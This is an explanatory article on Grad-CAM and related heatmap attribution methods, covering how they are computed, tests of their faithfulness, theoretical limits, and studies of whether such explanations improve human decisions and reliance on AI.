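# Do heatmap explanations such as Grad-CAM help people make decisions, and how should explanations suit expertise and urgency?

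## What is Grad-CAM, and what does its heatmap tell a person?

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) shows which regions of an image raised a neural network's score for a particular label. It produces a heatmap, often called a saliency map, which is a layer of colour over or beside the picture, usually red where the influence was strongest and blue where there was little or none. If a network labels a photograph "dog", the red patch may lie on the dog's head. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, presented the technique as a way to make such networks more transparent without altering or retraining them. Grad-CAM is an attribution method, meaning it scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output.

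Showing a radiologist which part of a scan led to an AI's diagnosis is meant to help them decide whether to accept it. Researchers have run many experiments to test whether people do decide better with such explanations. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, collected 68 of them, all on images. Grad-CAM supplied heatmaps in 57.4% of these, far more than any other method. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) also lists heatmaps as the most common way to mark the important regions of an image.

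### Classifiers, feature maps and gradients

An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "tiger cat" or "boxer". It computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional neural networks. In these networks, each layer slides many small filters across the image or the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern appears. Early filters detect simple patterns such as edges, and later ones detect patterns closer to an ear or a wheel. The final layers combine all the feature maps into class scores.

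A gradient is a rate of change. The gradient of the "tiger cat" score with respect to one number in a feature map is how fast the score rises or falls as that number increases very slightly. Training a network already requires gradients, so standard software can compute them in one backward pass through the layers.

### The computation

Grad-CAM takes its feature maps from the last convolutional layer. This layer is a compromise, because its filters respond to whole parts of objects and its maps still retain information about position, which later layers lose. Selvaraju and colleagues report in a longer version of the paper that the heatmaps became progressively worse when they used earlier layers.

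1. Choose a class and take its score, before the network turns scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every number in every feature map.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map, which leaves one weight per map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Set every negative value to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

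In symbols, with $s$ for the score of the chosen class, $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, $A^k_{ij}$ for the number in its row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of cells in a map:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight from step 3, $H$ is the heatmap before enlargement, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

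Suppose a very small network ends in two feature maps of four cells each:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradients average 0.5 over the first map and −0.2 over the second. So the first pattern speaks for the class and the second, more weakly, against it. Steps 4 and 5 give

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.2\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.6 \\ -0.2 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

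The bottom right corner gets the strongest colour, the top left half as much, and the other two corners none.

In this example, step 5 removes the largest response in either map, the 3 at the top right, from the finished picture. A viewer cannot tell that corner from one where the network found nothing. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values on purpose, because such regions probably belong to other classes and because keeping them sometimes made the maps spread beyond the object in question. The same paper offers a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to mark the regions that count against the chosen class.

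Real feature maps are bigger than this, but coarser than the smooth heatmap makes them look. In VGG-16 and AlexNet, the two networks used in the original human studies, the grid has 14 by 14 cells. Step 6 enlarges the grid by interpolating between cells, which creates the soft contours but adds no detail about the network.

Somebody also has to choose the class in step 1, and can choose any class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "tiger cat" map highlights the cat and the "boxer" map highlights the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues altered such a photograph imperceptibly until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability of more than 99.99%. The maps for the two animals still highlighted the right places, which they took as a sign of robustness. But this also means that a heatmap can highlight an object correctly when the network gives that object's class almost no probability, so a person can't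 judge the network's confidence from where the heatmap falls.

Grad-CAM's predecessor, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), worked only on networks with one particular final structure, so engineers had to rebuild and retrain any other kind to use it. Grad-CAM produces the same map on those networks and also works on many others, including ones that write captions. It is harder to apply to vision transformers, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and does not build its answer from convolutional feature maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of the adaptations, lists some that score individual patches and others that display the model's internal attention weights. For several, the published description is too incomplete to show which layer's values went into the map. The adaptations have similar names, but their heatmaps may not explain the same thing. Heatmaps are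 still spreading to new uses, and the system in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) produces a new one for each step of a model's reasoning about an image.

### Other attribution methods

The simplest alternative to Grad-CAM does not use feature maps. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, so the brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. The bright pixels tend to be scattered across the image. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) smooths these maps by adding random noise to about 50 copies of the image and averaging their gradient maps.

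A gradient can be zero even where a feature matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 entirely because of the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline such as an all-black image and changes it into the real image in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradients over these steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in value. The pixel scores then add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real image and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because its value doesn't change, even if it is part of the object being identified, such as a black ball.

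*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, a method that needs no access to the network's interior. LIME greys out random combinations of patches in an image, records how the network's output changes, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the output for images close to the original. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation.

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) keeps the Grad-CAM method but changes step 3, because a plain average gives more weight to patterns that cover a large area. In the paper's made-up example, three patterns cover 15, 4 and 2 cells of an 80-cell grid and receive weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller two nearly disappear from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ weights each cell's gradient separately, so several dogs in one photograph can all appear.

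With any of these methods, someone must decide how to turn numbers into colours, and Smilkov and colleagues found that this decision can considerably change the impression a map gives. For instance, a few extreme pixels can make the rest of the map almost black unless the designer caps their values.

### How the original paper tested its maps on people

Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that explanations should help researchers find an AI's faults where it is weaker than people, give users appropriate trust where it is about as good, and help it teach people where it is better. They tested part of this in two experiments with crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers saw "Guided Grad-CAM" images rather than plain heatmaps. These images are made by multiplying the heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method that produces sharp outlines but nearly the same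 image for every class.

In the first experiment, 43 workers looked at visualisations of photographs that contained two kinds of object. Each visualisation was made for one of the two, and the workers had to say which. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so Guided Grad-CAM helped moderately and guided backpropagation alone did not help.

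The second experiment concerned trust. In it, 54 workers compared AlexNet with VGG-16, the more accurate network, using only images that both had classified correctly. They saw one visualisation from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to +2. They favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation, an older method. Since both networks had given the same answers, it is striking that untrained people could pick the more accurate one from the visualisations alone. However, Guided Grad-CAM added only 0.27 points to the older method's result.

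The two experiments support the claim that Grad-CAM separates classes better than rival methods did in 2016, but they are weak evidence that it helps people make decisions. Neither had a condition without any visualisation, and workers never used the AI's advice to make their own decisions.

In the paper's most persuasive example, only the researchers themselves used the heatmaps. They trained a classifier on image-search results to tell doctors from nurses, and it reached only 82% accuracy on new pictures. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the classifier, its accuracy rose to 90%.

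### Two kinds of task, and the people who do them

In all three cases, people were judging the model. Müller calls such tasks AI-focused. They involve predicting what a model will answer, guessing whether it is right, or noticing that it relies on an accidental pattern in its training data. In a well-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to call any animal on snow a wolf, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3 after they saw LIME explanations that marked the snow.

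In an image-focused task, a person answers a question about the picture itself with the AI's help, such as which species a bird is or whether a scan shows a tumour. Of the studies in Müller's review, 54.4% used AI-focused tasks, 39.7% used image-focused ones, and the rest used both. A heatmap that is excellent for one kind of task may be useless for the other. For example, a red patch on the snow shows that the classifier relied on the snow, but it doesn't help someone identify the animal if they can already see that it is a husky.

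The users differ along similar lines. A developer knows how models fail and mostly does AI-focused work, such as finding faults before release. A clinician needs to diagnose a patient and knows the subject of the images, often much better than the workings of the AI. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that attributions could help developers extract rules from a network and show doctors which part of a scan led to a recommendation. Researchers most often study laypeople, who may have neither kind of knowledge. Laypeople took part in at least 61.8% of the experiments that Müller reviewed, compared with 8.8% for experts in the subject of the images and 5.9% for AI experts.

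### Where, but not what

Even a faithful heatmap, meaning one that correctly reflects what the model used, gives only a location (and many researchers doubt that heatmaps are faithful). Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show a map for a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker, that marks the black eye and red stripe on its head. The map doesn't show whether the colour, the shape or both mattered, and their maps mark the head or upper body of almost every bird, whatever the species. In another of their examples, a network estimates the ages of three people as 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and all three maps mark the eyes. Only further analysis identified the relevant features as large irises in the child and heavy wrinkles in the oldest face.

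Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced Grad-CAM that its heatmap easily finds the cat in a picture but leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. Heatmaps also can't mark features that have no specific location. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", it is responding to the tint of the whole picture, which no selection of patches can explain. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that maps drew participants' attention to the highlighted parts, and suggests that they may then have given too little weight to attributes such as colour or image quality. People can struggle to interpret saliency maps even when there are only two possible answers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), crowd workers used the maps to judge whether a model relied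 more on a picture or on its caption, and the maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, against 50% by chance.

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have never agreed on what saliency maps are for. They classify Grad-CAM as answering "Why husky?" and not "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture might be a good answer to the second question but irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat. A clinician hesitating between two diagnoses has a contrastive question like these, which a standard heatmap for the AI's top diagnosis does not answer.

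## Does the heatmap show what the model really used?

A faithful heatmap may not be plausible, because the model may have used parts of the image that a person wouldn't expect. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier took snow as a sign of a wolf, so when it mistook a husky for a wolf, a faithful heatmap would mark the snow. A heatmap that marked the dog's face would look more sensible, but it would be wrong and would hide the fault that the user most needs to know about.

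People can quickly check a heatmap's plausibility because they can see where the dog is. Researchers have had to find other ways to test faithfulness, since people can't see what the network computed.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise everyday objects, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the final layer and working down until none were left. Along the way, they made new heatmaps of the same photographs. If a heatmap depends on what the network has learned, it should change a great deal.

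In a companion test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. They trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their images hardly changed even when every weight was random. These images resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model. Selvaraju and colleagues showed crowd workers Guided Grad-CAM images in their two experiments, so those workers saw sharp outlines that depended little on the network's training.

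Grad-CAM's pass was less clear than this summary suggests. Its maps from the randomised Inception network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods, as measured by structural similarity (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two pictures look. Integrated Gradients also had a mixed result, since the shape of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at a map is a poor way to tell whether it reflects the model.

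Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later criticised the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They prove that pure noise gets an excellent result, because two unrelated noisy pictures have almost no structural similarity. Gradient maps are noisy, and this alone helps them pass.

The same paper explains why a faithful map may change only a little. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use the lake, whether its weights are learned or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in one such network, ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated with the original ones, so its explanations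 should have stayed similar too.

They also compared the methods on an occlusion test, which covers the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred patches, a few at a time, and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on this test.

The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained more than one object, and had one network name a digit and another name a shape. It found that guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and so passed the sanity check.

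Binder and colleagues still accept that a good explanation should depend on the model's weights. Randomising the weights can expose a method that ignores them, but passing this test is weak evidence that a heatmap shows what the model used, because random noise also passes. A method that fails on one network and one set of images may not fail on others.

### The flaw in averaging the gradients

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map. Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that this averaging can make the heatmap highlight places the model did not use.

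The small network from the earlier worked example had these two feature maps, with average gradients of 0.5 and −0.2:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Many sets of gradients have those averages. Suppose the actual ones are

$$G^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

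Grad-CAM uses only the averages, so its heatmap is the same as before, with a peak of 1.0 at the bottom right. But neither map contributes to the score in that corner, because the first map's gradient and the second map's value are both zero there.

HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging. It multiplies each value in a feature map by its own gradient and then adds up the maps:

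$$G^1 \odot A^1 + G^2 \odot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.6 \\ -0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell, and the arrow again replaces negative values with zero, which leaves only the top left corner. If the network ends in a single fully connected layer, which multiplies every value by a weight and adds up the results, the gradients are those weights. The four cells before the arrow then add up to 1.2, which is the class score apart from a constant, so the map is an exact breakdown of the score by location.

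Whether Grad-CAM has this problem depends on how the network ends. Many networks, including standard ResNets and DenseNets, use global average pooling, which averages each feature map down to one number, before a single fully connected layer. Every cell of a feature map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps. If a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps directly, HiResCAM is guaranteed to be correct and Grad-CAM is not. Neither method has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16 and AlexNet, which were used in the original human studies.

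*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) makes the same criticism with a different argument. It shows that when gradients vary from place to place, Grad-CAM can break the "dummy axiom", the rule that a feature with no effect on the output should score zero. Heatmaps for pooled networks have also been criticized. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) objects to the older CAM method, which works only on these networks, partly because its scores do not add up to the model's output and it can assign zero to a location that does affect the output.

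Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on everyday photographs, using a ResNet and a DenseNet with the pooling removed. For all 20 kinds of object, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the locations the models used. Yet these less faithful maps often looked more plausible to crowd workers, who saw 250 pairs of maps without being told which method had made which. For most kinds of object, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, they found Grad-CAM more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%.

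Grad-CAM can mislead doctors about which parts of a scan a model used. In one chest CT scan, HiResCAM indicated that a model had used the lungs to detect a lung abnormality, as it should. Grad-CAM's map of the same prediction highlighted the heart and the body wall, so a doctor who saw it might have rejected a sound prediction.

### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Researchers often test heatmaps by measuring how well they overlap with an object outlined by a person. Draelos and Carin argue that this cannot measure faithfulness. If a model recognises trains by the tracks, a faithful map marks the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train. Overlap can still show whether a heatmap would help someone find the object, which a doctor may want it to do.

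A 2022 benchmark measured this on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 images to create the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human comparison. Seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients, produced heatmaps for networks trained on the same collection of X-rays. The researchers scored the overlap with the reference and the "hit rate", the share of cases in which the strongest point fell inside the reference outline.

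Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network was generally the best automatic method, but its overlap with the reference was on average 24.0% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% worse. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hits. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but its hit rate was never significantly better than theirs.

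Accurate classification did not guarantee that the heatmap marked the right place. The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the map's strongest point fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. The map's overlap with the finding tended to increase with the network's confidence, but the correlation across all findings was weak, at 0.285.

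The heatmaps' low resolution explains some of this. Grad-CAM computed a 14 by 14 grid, which the researchers enlarged to fit X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell therefore covered a square roughly 140 pixels across, large enough to contain a small lesion.

A bad score may also come from the model. Suppose a network detects a disease from a hospital's marking in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful heatmap will highlight the marking and score badly. An unfaithful heatmap will score just as badly even if the network correctly uses the diseased tissue, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two cases. The averaging flaw is unlikely to explain Grad-CAM's results with DenseNet121, because the standard version of that network ends in global average pooling. It is more plausible that the misses came from coarse resolution or from what the model learned to rely on. The cause makes little difference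 to a doctor trying to locate a lesion, but a developer who guesses wrong might discard a good model or a good heatmap method.

### Heatmaps for vision-language models

The same difficulty also arises with vision-language models, which connect images with text. The widely used CLIP model turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores how closely they point in the same direction. A user can type any word and request a heatmap of its match with the image.

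Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, show that these maps often highlight an object even when the user types the wrong word. A photograph of a dog may produce a convincing map for "cat", with the dog lit up. The reason is that the embeddings of related words overlap. If $\theta$ is the angle between the embeddings $t$ of the two words, then

$$t_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta \; t_{\text{dog}} + r$$

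where $r$ is the part of "cat" that has nothing in common with "dog". Many heatmap methods are linear in the text embedding, at least approximately, so the "cat" map contains $\cos\theta$ times the "dog" map. The overlap is large. Across all pairs of the 1,000 class names in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the mean of $\cos\theta$ was 0.59, and no pair had a value of zero.

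They address this by removing from the typed word whatever it shares with a list of related concepts, and making the map from what remains. With Grad-CAM on CLIP, this raised the AUROC for telling present objects from absent ones from 65.4% to 71.8%. In a study with 200 people, participants were better at naming the class that a map was meant to explain, and more confident in their answers. The remedy is only partial, because in four of the nine combinations of method and model, including both that used Grad-CAM, maps for absent objects overlapped slightly more than before with the object in the picture.

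It is also debatable whether the original maps were unfaithful. According to Bilgiç and colleagues' own derivation, the dog's pixels raise CLIP's score for "cat" because the two words share part of their embedding. A map that highlights the dog may therefore correctly explain a crude score. The corrected map is easier to read, but it explains a modified query rather than the one CLIP scored.

Grad-CAM is also a weak choice for finding objects with CLIP. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, tested how well seven methods locate figures and symbols in paintings, such as Saint Sebastian or a jar of ointment. A result counted as correct if the overlap between a box drawn around the highlighted area and the true box was at least half of their combined area. On one collection, Grad-CAM succeeded in 7.0% of cases and CLIP Surgery, a method designed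 for CLIP, in 30.2%. On the other, the rates were 3.6% and 14.8%. These rates measure localisation, so they do not show which method's heatmap more faithfully reflects what CLIP used.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

Better engineering might fix coarse grids and averaged gradients, but some limits are mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves one for methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of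 the other features.

The theorem concerns questions about how the model would respond to a change, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased a little. Two models with a single feature show the problem. Both output 0 at the baseline, where the feature is 0, and 1 at the input, where the feature is 1. The first model's output rises steadily throughout. The second's rises to 1.5 at the halfway point, then falls, and is still falling at the input. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the difference in output, 1 − 0 = 1, for both models. Yet increasing the feature slightly from the input would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

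Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any two local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. Whatever rule the user applies to the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity here is the guaranteed rate of correct answers for models with the behaviour in question, and specificity is the guaranteed rate for models without it. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, and no rule has a better guarantee. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave one way near the input and quite differently further away. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption.

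This theorem describes the worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on individual pixels in three sets of small images. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. On tables of data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

*GRALIS* (2026) notes that Grad-CAM is not complete, so the theorem does not apply directly to it. The experiments did not include Grad-CAM either. The theorem therefore does not prove that Grad-CAM is uninformative, but Grad-CAM has no comparable guarantee of its own.

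A plain gradient still reliably shows the effect of extremely small changes to the input, and all the methods tested work on linear models. To see the effect of larger changes, a user can alter the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly. A developer who suspects that an X-ray model relies on a hospital's marking can learn more by editing the marking than by studying a heatmap.

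Retraining a model can also change which features an explanation ranks highest. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. For example, if a bank retrains a lending model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, each time with different random starting values, income may rank first about half the time. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking stable, but some features are then declared tied.

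Their work is mostly about tabular data, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated too, so a heatmap made for one network may not hold after the network is retrained. Averaging may help with images. In the chest X-ray benchmark, maps averaged over several saved versions of a network overlapped better with the reference outlines than maps from a single version, for all ten findings.

### Changing the model instead of the map

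In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation gives people information that the prediction alone does not. They count an explanation as informative if it narrows the possible models to a simpler set. A gradient at one point fails this test if the model could be any smooth function, because a function with that gradient can behave in almost any way a short distance away. The gradient passes if people already know that the model's gradients and curvature are small, so that its output and slope both change slowly. Günther and colleagues prove these results for tabular data and leave images to future work.

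This suggests training models to be smoother. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tried this with image classifiers in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They show that a one-layer model's gradient map changes less under small changes to the image when the model's curvature is low. They then used adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to fool it. The resulting maps were sparser and more stable when the researchers added noise to the image, but they could now shift even when the network's output barely changed. Blurring the feature maps inside the network during training reduced this side effect, though ordinarily trained networks still scored best on that measure in all six comparisons.

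In a study with 65 participants, people rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. These ratings measure plausibility. The method also made the networks less accurate. On ImageNette, a set of everyday photographs, accuracy fell from 96.3% with ordinary training to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% when blurring was added. Few doctors would accept that many extra errors for a tidier explanation. The tests used plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, so it is unclear whether Grad-CAM would benefit.

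The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019, calling on developers to stop explaining opaque models after the fact in high-stakes decisions and to use models that are interpretable by design. According to Günther and colleagues, Rudin objected that after-the-fact explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". An explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which.

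Günther and colleagues' result weakens the usual reply that after-the-fact methods work with any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy to get an explanation. The explanations carry the least information for complex models, which are the models people most need explained. But the result does not show that an interpretable model can match a deep network on X-rays, and a hospital may reasonably prefer the more accurate system if it can test that system in other ways.

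A middle course is to choose a network whose design makes the heatmap exact. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network with global average pooling or HiResCAM on one that ends in a single fully connected layer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a similar approach, using a transformer built to show what each patch of the image contributes. Its maps changed considerably when the researchers randomised the weights. Such designs let people inspect the last step of the calculation, but the earlier layers, which turn pixels into features, remain opaque.

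## How is the benefit of an explanation measured, and what do the pooled results show?

A heatmap can be faithful to the model without improving anyone's decisions, so researchers have to test its benefit in experiments with people. The result depends heavily on what they compare the heatmap with.

### What a study has to compare

If a study has radiologists look for fractures with an AI that gives an answer and a heatmap, the researchers can compare the radiologists' accuracy with three other figures.

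| Compared with | Who decides, and with what help | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | A radiologist without any AI | Whether the answer and heatmap together help |
| AI alone | The AI, without a radiologist | Whether involving a radiologist helps |
| Prediction-only | A radiologist who sees the AI's answer but no heatmap | Whether the heatmap helps |

Suppose radiologists are right 70% of the time on their own, 78% with the AI's answer, and 78% with both the answer and a heatmap. The heatmap adds nothing. But a study without the prediction-only condition would find a gain of eight percentage points, and readers would probably credit the heatmap.

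For *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues recruited 300 people online and put 50 in each of six groups. Three groups judged from census data whether a person had a high income, and three judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw an AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a short rule that explained it.

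On the income task, people who saw predictions with explanations were more accurate than people working alone (p < 0.001), but so were people who saw only the predictions. The two groups with AI help did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, none of the three groups differed significantly. The researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small benefit of the explanations.

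The results were even worse when people were compared with the AI alone. Of the 200 people who had AI help, only 14 were more accurate than the predictions they saw, and only four of those 14 had explanations. The other 186 would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction.

Some heatmap studies can't separate the benefit of the heatmap from the benefit of the AI. Müller excluded several experiments on finding targets in images for this reason. This is unfortunate, since heatmaps show locations and ought to help people find things. Other researchers compared their participants with random guessing, which is a very weak test. In one such study, the possible answers had labels like "class 1" and "class 2", so only the heatmaps distinguished them.

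### Higher accuracy can hide worse reliance

Even with the right comparison, accuracy alone can be misleading. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. People see each answer and either accept or reverse it.

Without heatmaps, people accept 90% of the AI's 80 right answers and correct 40% of its 20 wrong ones, which makes 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions. With heatmaps, they accept 95% of the right answers but correct only 25% of the wrong ones, which makes 76 + 5 = 81. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, rises from 60% to 75%.

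In general, if $p$ is the AI's accuracy, $a$ the share of its right answers that people accept, and $o$ their overreliance, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-o)$$

The heatmaps raised $a$ by 0.05 and $o$ by 0.15, so accuracy changed by 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01. The two effects cancel out when the AI is right 75% of the time, and with a less accurate AI the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy. If the AI were right in only 60 of the 100 cases, people would make 54 + 16 = 70 correct decisions without heatmaps and 57 + 10 = 67 with them. Researchers who test AIs of different accuracy may therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether heatmaps help, even if people react to the heatmaps in the same way.

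Accuracy also counts all errors equally. In the first example, heatmaps kept people from wrongly overruling the AI in four cases but led them to miss three of its errors. If those three errors are overlooked fractures, a hospital may not find this tradeoff acceptable.

A good study therefore reports separately how often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. Alufaisan and colleagues found that participants followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, whether or not they saw explanations. Few heatmap studies provide such figures. In Müller's review, 77.9% of the experiments measured accuracy and 13.2% measured agreement with the AI.

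### Ratings, behaviour and automatic metrics

Experiments on real decisions are expensive, so researchers often use a substitute, such as asking people how much they trust an explanation or having them predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether these substitutes give the same result as real decisions.

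Their participants saw 24 photographs of meals. For each one, a simulated AI judged whether the fat content was above a certain percentage, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised, not with heatmaps. In one experiment, 183 people did what the researchers call a proxy task, predicting what the AI would decide. In another, people judged the fat content themselves, and comparison groups had either no explanations or no AI.

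People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while people who made their own decisions trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients. But the second group was better at recognising the AI's errors when shown similar meals, so a designer who relied on that group's ratings would have chosen the explanation that helped them less in spotting errors.

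Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it. Asking people to think aloud may also change the result. In a third study, the researchers found signs that participants put in more effort when they had to describe their reasoning.

AI-focused tasks can still be very informative about whether heatmaps are useful to developers and safety evaluators, as Müller points out.

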